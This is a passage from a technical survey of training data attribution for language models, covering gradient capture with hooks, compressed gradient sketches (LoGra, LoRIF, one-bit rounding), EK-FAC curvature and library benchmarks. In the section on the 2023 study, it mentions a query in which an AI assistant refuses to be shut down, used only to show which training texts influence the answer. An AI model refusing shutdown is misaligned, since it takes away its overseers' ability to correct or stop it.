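For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the limit is 2,048 tokens. A 512-token example has 4.2 million numbers in its factors, a quarter of the 16.8 million in its gradient. The limit is higher for wider layers. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, some layers map 3,584 inputs to 18,944 outputs, so their limit is about 3,014 tokens.

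Projection reverses the choice between storing the factors and storing their product. With 64 numbers per side, the factors take less space only for examples shorter than $64\times64/128=32$ tokens. The projected factors of a 512-token example would take 65,536 numbers, 16 times as many as their product, so a log of sketches should store the product.

Unprojected factors are still far too large to save for a whole training set, but they are useful as a temporary form in GPU memory. The inner product of two gradients can come straight from them:

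$$\Big\langle \sum_t g_ta_t^{\top},\ \sum_s g'_sa_s'^{\top}\Big\rangle=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}(a_t^{\top}a'_s)(g_t^{\top}g'_s).$$

The double sum covers every pair of tokens, so the number of terms grows with the square of the text length. For each layer, the library *dattri-LLM* estimates how much computation both routes need and uses the one that needs less. In a test on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, always forming the gradients took 16% to 50% longer than this automatic choice for texts of 32 to 512 tokens. Always using the factors took about 17% longer than the automatic choice at 2,048 tokens.

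The factors also keep each token's contribution separate, so they can be used to score each token of a training text. A finished sketch can't be used this way because it has already summed over the tokens. In one query from *dattri-LLM*, the model has to complete a sentence about the high school that Michael Jordan attended "in Wilmington", and one training paragraph contains that fact. The highest-scoring token in that paragraph was the first part of "Wilmington" with EK-FAC and the word "in" with plain inner products.

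In pretraining, developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, so a sketch of the sequence mixes their gradients. If the model cannot attend across document boundaries, the software can produce a sketch for each document by summing over only that document's tokens, but it has to do this at capture time.

### LoGra's results on Llama 3

Choe and colleagues ran their largest test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model. They computed sketches for 1 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, using 64 numbers per side. They computed the gradients from the finished public model rather than during its training run. They also assumed, without confirmation, that most of OpenWebText was in Meta's training data.

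The table compares LoGra with EK-FAC influence functions on one A100 GPU. A pair is one query scored against one training example.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Disk storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Queries scored together | 4 | 256 |
| Training examples scored together | 4 | 256 |
| Pairs per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |

LoGra scored pairs almost 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC, but much of that speedup came from larger batches. With four queries at a time, it scored 1,600 pairs per second, 131 times the speed of EK-FAC. The sketches make larger batches possible because they can be scored from disk, so the GPU doesn't have to hold the model's weights and activations.

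The speed also excludes the time to build the store. At LoGra's best rate of 4,696 tokens per second, logging 1 billion tokens takes about 59 hours. Scoring 256 queries takes less than two hours more, whereas Choe and colleagues estimate 11,300 GPU hours for EK-FAC. Including logging, LoGra is about 185 times faster for the first 256 queries, and only later queries get the full speedup. The EK-FAC baseline recomputed every training gradient for each group of four queries. Compressing the queries, as Grosse and colleagues do, lets hundreds of them share one pass and should narrow the gap.

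Llama 3 is too expensive to retrain, so the accuracy tests used smaller models (two image classifiers and GPT-2), with 128 numbers per side. Choe and colleagues measured the LDS using 100 random halves of the training data and also ran counterfactual retraining. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC but clearly better than both plain gradient inner products and a method that compares the model's internal representations. It also beat TRAK on the image classifiers; the paper didn't test TRAK on GPT-2. These tests also used gradients from finished checkpoints.

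For Llama 3, Choe and colleagues instead checked whether the top-scoring texts resembled the model's answers. Raw scores often favoured outliers with very large gradients, so they divided each score by a measure of the training example's influence on itself. After this adjustment, the top text for an answer about a dream-manipulation product was an article on inducing lucid dreams. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the top texts were often unrelated to the query. A matching topic makes a score more plausible, but it doesn't show that removing the text would change the answer.

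### Hooks in a training loop

PyTorch, the framework that these tools use, lets a developer attach hooks to a model. A hook is a function that runs automatically whenever a chosen layer finishes its forward or backward computation. With *dattri-LLM*, capture during training works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer selects the layers and fixes the random seeds for their projections.
2. In the forward pass, a hook on each layer records the input vectors.
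3. In the backward pass, a second hook receives the output gradients, projects both sets of vectors and keeps only the projected versions.
4. When the last of these hooks has run, the software saves the gradients with an identifier for each example and the step number.
5. The optimizer updates the model as usual, and the next step begins.

The developer only has to wrap the existing training call in one block of code, without changing the training loop, optimizer or trainer. *dattri-LLM* demonstrates this with Hugging Face's Trainer, the reinforcement-learning library TRL, and the trainer for OLMo, an open language model.

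The library has no access to the training loop, so it infers from the hooks when a step ends. It tracks which layers ran in the forward pass and waits for each one's backward hook to fire. Some training programs save memory by discarding activations and repeating the forward pass later, which runs the forward hooks again. The library detects this and counts the pass only once. Other programs split a large batch into several smaller ones before each update. The library can merge these into one record because the parameters don't change between them.

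Hooks capture the gradient of the loss used in the training loop. If the loop averages the loss over a batch of eight examples, each example's captured gradient is an eighth of the gradient of its own loss. If it averages over all the tokens in the batch, the factor changes with the lengths of the texts. The scaling must be logged at every step so that gradients from different batches can be compared. The sketch describes the raw gradient, before an optimizer such as Adam turns it into an update.

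Training shuffles the data, so the log must record which training example produced each stored gradient. *dattri-LLM* identifies an example by a hash, a short code computed from the example's contents, and records each step at which the example appeared. It writes the gradients to disk before it adds them to the index, so an interrupted run leaves a readable log.

There are two common ways to divide the training of a large model across many processors. With distributed data parallel training (DDP), each processor holds a full copy of the model and handles part of the batch. The hooks run before the processors combine their gradients, so each processor can capture its own examples. Fully sharded data parallel training (FSDP) also splits the parameters across processors. Some of PyTorch's usual gradient hooks don't run in this mode, and *dattri-LLM* detects the end of a step from a signal at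 the end of the backward pass. In both cases, each processor writes its own files, and the library combines their indexes when someone reads the log.

### Four software libraries

LogIX comes from the LoGra team, and Bergson comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Kronfluence implements EK-FAC. Researchers at the University of Illinois and Google released *dattri-LLM* in September 2026.

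| Library | Compresses training gradients | Capture during training |
|---|---|---|
| LogIX | Yes, with LoGra | Possible in a custom loop |
| Kronfluence | No | No |
| Bergson | Yes, with random projection | Through Hugging Face's Trainer |
| *dattri-LLM* | Yes, with several methods | In most PyTorch training loops |

LogIX uses hooks and can wrap a developer's own training code, but its standard examples contain no optimizer step, so they log gradients from a fixed model after training. In the Hugging Face version, logix-project tells users to call a log-extraction function instead of the training function. LogIX writes one batch of gradients to disk while the GPU computes the next, which hides some of the write time. LogIX is compatible with FSDP according to logix-project, but supports only DDP according to *dattri-LLM*.

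As described in *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Kronfluence loads the trained weights of a finished model, fits the curvature and then scores every query against every training example. It covers linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions, the standard layers of image models. *dattri-LLM* covers more types, including the embedding layers that turn tokens into vectors and the normalisation layers that rescale activations. LoGra's two-sided projection does not apply to normalisation layers because their gradient isn't an outer product.

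Bergson's main command collects gradients at one saved checkpoint and writes them to disk, and a search index then finds the closest matches to a query. For a fixed set of queries, it can save only the scores instead of the gradients. A separate add-on for Hugging Face's Trainer saves gradients while the model trains. *Tracing the memory of neural nets with data attribution*, EleutherAI's notes for the first release in September 2025, explains that the gradients are stored in the order of the data set and that a setting also saves the step at which each example appeared. Without that setting, the log would mix gradients from many versions of the model with no record of which version produced each one.

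*dattri-LLM* compares the speed of all four libraries at fixed checkpoints. The first two columns of results show training sequences per second for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four H200 GPUs (higher is better). The last two show seconds to process 1,024 sequences with Pythia-410M on one A40 GPU (lower is better).

| Library | Qwen, inner products | Qwen, EK-FAC | Pythia, projected inner products | Pythia, unprojected EK-FAC |
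|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dattri-LLM* | 186 | 116 | 41 | 223 |
| Bergson | 43 | 1 | 39 | 278 |
| Kronfluence | 64 | 1 | Not supported | 347 |
| LogIX | 35 | 26 | 68 | Out of memory |

The gaps for EK-FAC on Qwen are wide partly because *dattri-LLM* and LogIX used projected gradients, while Bergson and Kronfluence worked with full-size curvature matrices. On Pythia, where the settings match, *dattri-LLM* was only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the other two at unprojected EK-FAC, and Bergson was slightly faster at projected inner products. EleutherAI has since released newer versions of Bergson, including 2.4.0 in October 2026.

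A pass run after training can save time by skipping the weight gradients, which only the optimizer uses. For *dattri-LLM* on Pythia-410M, computing them made the pass 7% to 19% slower. Training computes these gradients anyway.

### How much capture slows training

The clearest measurement comes from EleutherAI's *Bergson*, whose first release notes report that saving gradients during training added about 17% to the running time. Its October 2026 page still gives that figure. Neither page specifies the model or hardware.

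Arithmetic probably accounts for little of that 17% slowdown. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a normal training step needs about 50 million multiplications per token, and LoGra's projections with 64 numbers per side add about 0.5 million, or 1%. Much of the slowdown may come from running many small operations and moving the results from the GPU to disk. If so, faster storage and better scheduling could reduce it.

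*dattri-LLM* reports a larger slowdown for a task that does more than capture gradients. A standard step of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B took 89 milliseconds. A step took 146 milliseconds, 64% longer, when the library also captured the gradients, compared them with the gradient of a validation example and removed the lower-scoring half of each batch from the update. The paper says capture itself adds almost no overhead but does not time it separately. The task doesn't require saving gradients to disk.

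*Traceprop* (2026) presents a tool that projects the factors during training and estimates the curvature from them in the same pass. It had a quarter of the best existing tool's overhead for a model with 1 billion parameters, and under half for one with 6.9 billion, even when the other tool also ran during training.

EleutherAI and *dattri-LLM* report running times but not the extra GPU memory that capture needs during training. A rough calculation suggests that this memory can be small. For 200 layers with 4,096 inputs and outputs each, and a batch of eight 512-token sequences on each GPU, the projection matrices and projected factors would take about 420 MB in half precision. Keeping every layer's unprojected factors until the end of the step would take about 13 GB.

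## What does curvature add, and how does EK-FAC estimate it?

With sketches captured during the backward pass, inner products between gradients take little computation, but a plain inner product often ranks the wrong examples first. Almost every text pushes a language model's parameters in some of the same directions, such as those that control how often common words appear. Two gradients can match strongly in these directions even if the texts are otherwise unrelated. Inverse curvature reduces the weight of directions that many examples share and increases the weight of rarer ones. The full curvature matrix is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) as the de facto standard for influence functions.

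### Common and rare directions

Suppose a model has two parameters and 100 training examples. Every example has a gradient of 3 or −3 for the first parameter. Only four examples affect the second parameter, with gradients of 1 or −1, and these four cover every combination of signs across the two parameters. The average squared gradient, used here as the curvature, is 9 for the first parameter and 4/100 = 0.04 for the second. The query gradient is (3, 1). The table shows scores for two of the training examples, without the minus sign in the influence formula.

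| Example | Gradient | Plain inner product | With inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (3, 0) | 9 | 1 |
| D | (−3, 1) | −8 | 24 |

C agrees with the query only in the common direction, and D only in the rare one. The plain inner product ranks C first and gives D a negative score. Weighting by the inverse curvature ranks D first by a wide margin, because only three other examples affect the second parameter.

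Grosse and colleagues saw a similar difference in a language model with 810 million parameters. The training texts ranked highest by plain inner product had no noticeable relation to the query, while those ranked highest by EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the curvature matrix has 281 trillion entries and would take 563 TB in half precision. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces this matrix with two matrices that take 67 MB together. It works as follows:

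1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each layer has its own curvature matrix and the entries linking different layers are zero.
2. For each token in a sample of data, record the layer's input vector $a$ and its output gradient $g$. Average $aa^\top$ over the tokens to get the matrix $A$, and average $gg^\top$ to get the matrix $E$.
3. Combine the two matrices. The gradient of the weight in row $r$ and column $c$ is $g_ra_c$, so the curvature entry linking it to the weight in row $r'$ and column $c'$ is the average of $g_ra_c\,g_{r'}a_{c'}$. K-FAC assumes that the inputs are independent of the output gradients, which makes this average equal to $A_{cc'}E_{rr'}$. The matrix of all such products is the Kronecker product $A\otimes E$.
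4. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $E$, the directions that each matrix stretches without turning. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector of $A\otimes E$ combines one eigenvector from each matrix, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs.

The software never needs to build $A\otimes E$. Let $V$ be the query's gradient for the layer, written as a matrix, and let $Q_A$ and $Q_E$ hold the eigenvectors as columns, with eigenvalues $\alpha_c$ and $\epsilon_r$. The software rotates the gradient, divides each entry by its damped curvature, and rotates back:

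$$\tilde V=Q_E^\top VQ_A,\qquad \tilde W_{rc}=\frac{\tilde V_{rc}}{\epsilon_r\alpha_c+\lambda},\qquad W=Q_E\tilde WQ_A^\top.$$

The layer's influence score is then the inner product of $W$ with a training example's gradient, and the total score is the sum over layers.

### EK-FAC: corrected eigenvalues

K-FAC's independence assumption can make its curvature estimate badly wrong. For example, a layer with one input and one output might have an input of 2 and an output gradient of 0 on half of the tokens, and an input of 0 and an output gradient of 2 on the other half. The weight's gradient is always zero, so the curvature is zero. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, which are both 2, and gets 4. If the input and output gradient are instead both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the rest, K-FAC still gets 4, but the correct curvature is 8.

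*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced EK-FAC to correct this. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly. If $V_i$ is the layer's gradient for example $i$, the corrected eigenvalue is

$$\Lambda_{rc}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Q_E^\top V_iQ_A\big)_{rc}^2,$$

and $\Lambda_{rc}$ takes the place of $\epsilon_r\alpha_c$ in the formula above. For the layer with one input and one output, this gives the correct values of 0 and 8. In larger layers it has far more freedom to fit the data. K-FAC's scaling has only as many free numbers as the layer has inputs and outputs combined, as *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) points out, while EK-FAC's has one per weight. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, that is 8,192 against 16.8 million.

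The correction matters especially for language models, because the gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens. For a text of 512 tokens, the average squared gradient is 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions are unrelated, and 512² = 262,144 times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammar to be closer to the first case and directions related to topic closer to the second. They therefore fit $A$ and $E$ as if the tokens were independent, and then fit $\Lambda$ to gradients summed over whole texts.

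### Sampled labels and true labels

Fitting $E$ and $\Lambda$ takes gradients, and gradients depend on the label that the model is supposed to predict. The Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For one input $x$ it is

$$F(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)^\top,$$

averaged over the data. For language models with the usual loss, summed over tokens, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the true labels from the training data instead, and in general it does not equal the Gauss-Newton matrix.

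Suppose a classifier has a single output score and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the score is 0.1 for "yes" and −0.9 for "no". Weighting the squared gradients by the model's probabilities gives $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which is the exact curvature of the loss. Squaring only the true label's gradient instead gives 0.01 if the label is "yes", which is nine times too small, or 0.81 if it is "no", which is nine times too large. These errors cancel over many such examples only if the label is "yes" 90% of the time.

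Grosse et al. and Bae et al. both use sampled labels. At each position in a text, the software draws a next token from the model's predictions and runs the backward pass as if that token were correct, leaving the input text unchanged. It usually draws only one token per position, which adds some noise.

Hooks in a training loop can collect $A$ without another backward pass, because $A$ depends only on the layer's inputs. Ordinary training computes gradients only for the true labels, so if the hooks also collect $E$ and $\Lambda$ from these gradients, the result approximates the empirical Fisher matrix. Approximating the true Fisher matrix requires a second backward pass with sampled labels, although this pass can use just a sample of the data.

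### What each approximation costs

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much accuracy each approximation loses. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, so that they could compute the exact Hessian and retrain about 5,000 times per setting. To measure the error of an approximate inverse, they applied it to a training gradient, multiplied the result by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the outcome was from the original gradient. They added one approximation at a time:

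- The first step replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix.
- The next step sets the curvature between layers to zero.
- EK-FAC then replaces each layer's eigenvectors with combinations of those of $A$ and $E$.
- K-FAC also replaces the corrected eigenvalues with products.

The table shows each step's share of the added error and of the drop in LDS for an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 epochs (passes over the data).

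| Approximation | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Independent layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC's eigenvectors | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Better approximations generally gave a better LDS. K-FAC's eigenvalues were the largest source of error in most settings, so it is worth correcting them, as EK-FAC does. But EK-FAC still treats layers as independent, which caused almost half of the drop in LDS in the fully trained network. After only 10 epochs, most of the drop came from using the Gauss-Newton matrix. If larger models behave the same way, approximating that matrix more closely would help little with gradients recorded early in training. But the networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues used no damping. Adding it would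 probably change how much each approximation contributes to the drop.

### The 2023 study of large language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, applying it to four pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier influence work had 300 million parameters. They analysed only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. The damping in the two-parameter example would be 0.45, which would cut D's score from 24 to 1.1 and C's from 1 to 0.95.

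Retraining was too expensive, so they tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the parameters respond when one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the objective

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved. It is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output, so for squared error it grows with the squared distance between the two outputs. At $\theta^s$, the average divergence has zero gradient and its second derivative is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The parameters therefore start to move at a rate of $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, as in the damped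 influence formula, even if training never converged.

The tests used small regression and image models and the 810-million-parameter language model. The researchers minimised the objective accurately for the small models and approximated the minimum with many optimizer steps for the language model. On every task, EK-FAC's scores correlated better with the PBRF than plain inner products did. They were about as accurate as scores from LiSSA, an older iterative method, and took far less time to compute when there were several queries. This supports EK-FAC as an approximation to the damped formula, but the researchers did not test how well the PBRF predicts the effect of retraining.

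Fitting the curvature takes a lot of memory. For a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, the eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues take $N_i/N_o+N_o/N_i+1$ times as much space as the weights, which is 3 times for a square layer and 5.25 times for an MLP layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split $A$ and $E$ into two blocks each, which lowers the 5.25 to about 3.1. In a test on the smallest model, this split changed the scores only slightly.

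Computing the training gradients took most of the time. One way to reduce this was to use TF-IDF, a standard search formula, to keep only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with a query, but this filter would miss texts related to the query only by meaning. The main results instead came from scanning at least 10 million unfiltered texts of 512 tokens each, a fraction of the pretraining data, and reusing each text's gradient for many compressed queries. At six operations per parameter per token, scanning 10 million texts with the 52-billion-parameter model takes about $1.6\times10^{21}$ operations, or roughly 1,100 hours on one GPU running at 400 trillion operations per second.

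The larger models' most influential training texts were more closely related to the query's meaning. For a query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, the smallest model's top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but were at most vaguely related in meaning. The largest model's top 20 included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert. The researchers also translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish. English training texts had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

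In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but no single text dominated. Apart from famous quotations, the study found no clear case of the assistant copying a training text.

On average, influence was spread evenly across the network's layers. But the middle layers had the most influence for mathematics, programming and translation, and the upper layers had the most for simple facts and memorised quotations. Scores from the last layer alone would therefore miss much of the influence.

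The researchers tested how word order affects influence, using invented facts such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Training sentences with the same order strongly influenced the model's ability to complete this sentence with the name. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and deleting the rest of the sentence didn't change it, so only the name seemed to matter. The researchers suggest that lower layers represent the preceding words and upper layers represent the words the model is about to predict, so learning a fact in one order may not update the parameters needed for the other.

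A model might still learn to reverse a fact through larger changes during training that influence functions miss. The comparison across model sizes also depends partly on a filter, which usually keeps texts out of the displayed examples if their influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. The study could not determine whether those texts were errors or real influences.

### Improving on EK-FAC with iteration

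More computation cannot remove the errors that come from EK-FAC's assumptions. Iterative methods avoid most of these assumptions because they only need to multiply vectors by the Gauss-Newton matrix, which software can do without building the matrix. To apply the inverse to a query gradient $q$, LiSSA repeats the step

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)v_k-q\big],$$

using a fresh batch of data each time. The steps stop changing $v$, apart from noise, when $(G+\lambda I)v=q$.

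The iteration converges slowly in directions of low curvature. In the two-parameter example, with no damping, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and $v$ starting at zero, the first entry is within 1% of its correct value after two steps. The second entry takes about 1,150 steps to get that close and is only a third of its correct value after 100. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as extra damping.

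*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's estimate and multiplies the correction at each step by EK-FAC's inverse curvature, which speeds up convergence in the slow directions. The method needed 200 to 300 steps per query. For GPT-2, 300 steps with 16 texts each use 4,800 texts, about one pass over the 4,656 fine-tuning texts.

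ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting, often to around 0.5 for a single model and 0.6 when its scores were averaged over several trained models. The largest gain was for a convolutional image network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. This gain probably overstates the benefit for language models, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues also found that keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS on two image tasks, which is evidence against compression methods that discard the other directions.

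Two other methods avoid both EK-FAC and long iteration for each query. Arnoldi iteration uses repeated curvature-vector products to find a small set of dominant curvature directions, then works only within those directions. DataInf, designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA, replaces the inverse of the average curvature with an average of simple inverses, one for each training example.

### What to save and what to refit

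A training-time log can omit EK-FAC's matrices if there is a checkpoint from the same step. A developer can later load the checkpoint, run a sample of the training data through it and fit the curvature. For a square layer, the checkpoint's weights take a third of the space of the EK-FAC fit, and they allow a refit with more data or a better method.

| Quantity | Checkpoint saved at that step | No checkpoint at that step |
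|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Fit it later from a data sample | Collect it during training |
| Per-example gradients | Recompute them in a later pass | Log them during training |

Without a checkpoint, recovering either quantity later requires repeating that part of the training run. Training software can collect curvature during the run, as it did when EK-FAC was first used for optimization. That version recomputed the eigenvectors only once every several batches. The eigenvalue correction can't be computed until the eigenvectors are known, so during training it has to use eigenvectors from slightly older parameters.

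The data sample used to fit EK-FAC, or at least a list of its examples, should be saved with the checkpoint. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) fits EK-FAC on a curated subset of 1 million texts and notes that choosing different data changes the influence scores. Outside researchers often have to guess at a suitable sample, because developers rarely publish their training data.

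Curvature statistics cannot replace per-example gradients. They average over many examples, so they do not show what each one contributed. They also lose each gradient's sign, because reversing an example's gradient $g$ leaves $gg^\top$ unchanged but turns a helpful example into a harmful one.

Random-projection sketches can be combined with curvature estimated later from the same checkpoint. The software applies the inverse curvature to the full query gradient, projects the result with the logged seed, and takes plain inner products with the stored sketches. This avoids inverting a compressed curvature matrix, but the sketches may need many dimensions because inverse curvature magnifies the query gradient in flat directions, and the noise in each comparison grows with the norm of the projected vector. Grosse and colleagues doubted that low-dimensional projections would work well for influence,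 because inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important.

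## How small can the stored gradients be, and how large is the whole log?

If inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, an accurate sketch needs many numbers, so keeping the log small requires storing each number in less space. A log's size is the number of training examples, times the count of numbers kept per example, times the bits per number. Most of the sketches described so far use 16 or 32 bits per number. Newer methods keep a single bit per number, or store a large sketch as two short vectors, and use the saved space to make the sketch longer. These methods could shrink the log of a 15-trillion-token training run from tens of petabytes to hundreds of terabytes (1 PB is 1,000 TB).

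### Rounding each number to a few bits

Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *QLESS*, tested how few bits a sketch needs. They started from LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by comparing the gradients of candidate examples with those of examples from a target task. If $x_m$ is one number in a sketch and $S$ is the largest absolute value in that sketch, QLESS stores the integer

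$$q_m=\mathrm{round}\Big((2^{b-1}-1)\,\frac{x_m}{S}\Big)$$

in $b$ bits. With one bit, it stores only the sign.

The test used about 270,000 instruction-following examples and sketches of 8,192 numbers each. The software computed the gradients in separate passes at checkpoints from a short warm-up run. Ananta and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the 5% of examples with the highest scores. The table shows average results on three benchmarks, in percent.

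| Selection | Gradient store | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | None | 70.35 | 64.71 |
| 16 bits | 16.54 GB | 71.30 | 66.22 |
| 4 bits | 4.14 GB | 70.87 | 66.31 |
| 2 bits | 2.07 GB | 71.15 | 65.81 |
| 1 bit | 1.03 GB | 70.72 | 65.93 |

One-bit sketches did nearly as well as 16-bit sketches, but random selection was only 1 to 1.5 points behind. Results for Llama varied by about 2 points or more between repeated trials, so this test gives little information about how well rounding preserves individual scores.

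Storing each number in two bits can give worse results than storing it in one. With two bits, the formula allows only −1, 0 and 1, and any number whose absolute value is less than half the largest rounds to zero. If the 8,192 numbers follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them become zero. Setting the scale from the average absolute value instead of the largest raised the two-bit score for Llama-2-7B from 47.25 to 48.07. One-bit sketches, which keep only each number's sign and so round nothing to zero, scored 48.46 on the same model.

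Storing only the sign of each number in a sketch can be enough. Suppose the log stores signs, the query's sketch keeps full precision, and the numbers in both follow a normal distribution. The inner product is then multiplied, on average, by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Correcting for this factor multiplies the noise variance by $\pi/2\approx1.57$ for unrelated gradients. A one-bit sketch therefore needs 57% more numbers than a 16-bit sketch for the same error, but takes about a tenth of the space.

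### LoRIF: two short vectors per layer

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses LoGra's sketches further. LoGra stores a small matrix for each layer, for instance 64 by 64. LoRIF approximates this matrix by the outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, so it stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It finds the vectors by multiplying a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn, rescaling as it goes. It can also store several pairs per layer for a closer approximation.

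This works well if the tokens in a text push a layer in similar ways. In the earlier two-token example, where the gradient matrix had rows $(3,7)$ and $(-1,-1)$, one pair of vectors captures 99.6% of the matrix's squared length. One pair captured less in real sketches, with 30% to 39% for GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, and 55% to 74% for Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

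A longer sketch also needs a larger curvature matrix. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, dividing each side of the gradient matrix by 4 leaves 147,456 numbers. The curvature matrix for these numbers would take 87 GB at four bytes per entry. LoRIF instead keeps only the $r$ directions $v_i$ in which the training sketches are largest, with curvatures $\sigma_i^2$. If $q$ and $g$ are the sketches of the query and a training example, the layer's score is

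$$\frac1\lambda\Big[q^\top g-\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}(v_i^\top q)(v_i^\top g)\Big].$$

The formula starts with the plain inner product and subtracts most of the agreement in the common directions. With 4,096 directions, the GPT-2 layer needs 2.4 GB instead of 87 GB.

The earlier example with curvatures of 9 and 0.04 shows the effect of dropping a direction. With damping of 0.45, the exact scores were 0.95 for C, which agrees with the query only in the common direction, and 1.09 for D, which agrees with it only in the rare one. If LoRIF keeps only the common direction, C still scores 0.95 and D's score rises to 1.27, which is too high but still correctly ranks D above C.

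### Larger sketches, stored crudely

Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on GPT-2 with 232,585 texts of 512 tokens and computed all the gradients after training. The projection divides each side of a layer's gradient matrix by the reduction factor in the table, so a lower factor means a larger sketch. Times are for 487 queries, and 1 GiB is about 1.07 GB.

| Method | Reduction factor | Pairs per layer | LDS | Storage | Query time |
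|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | None | None | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 8 | Whole matrix | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGra | 16 | Whole matrix | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s |
| LoGra | 32 | Whole matrix | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |

Storing an approximation of a large sketch worked better than storing a smaller sketch exactly. With a factor of 4 and one pair of vectors per layer, LoRIF took less than half the space of LoGra's smallest store and had an LDS about 50% higher. Making the sketch matrix four times as large only doubles the storage for one pair of vectors, while storing four pairs quadruples it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend enlarging the sketch as far as possible before adding pairs.

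The crude storage still lowers accuracy. Keeping the whole matrices at a factor of 4, with the same number of curvature directions, raised the LDS from 0.207 to 0.353 but increased storage from 16.6 GiB to 2,298 GiB. Using four times as many curvature directions raised the LDS to 0.388. A random projection can therefore come close to EK-FAC on this task, but it takes 10 MiB of storage for each 512-token text.

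LoRIF also had a higher LDS than GraSS at equal storage, with 0.207 against 0.097 at 16.6 GiB and 0.139 against 0.053 at 4.1 GiB. GraSS speeds up the projection but stores the resulting vector in full.

For the larger models, Li and colleagues used released checkpoints and fine-tuning data, with 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they used the batch version of the tail-patch score. The batches contained 8 examples for OLMo and 48 for Apertus, so scores for the two models are not comparable. LoRIF stored one pair of vectors per layer. Times are for 1,000 queries.

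| Model | Method | Reduction factor | Tail-patch | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 128 | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 128 | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
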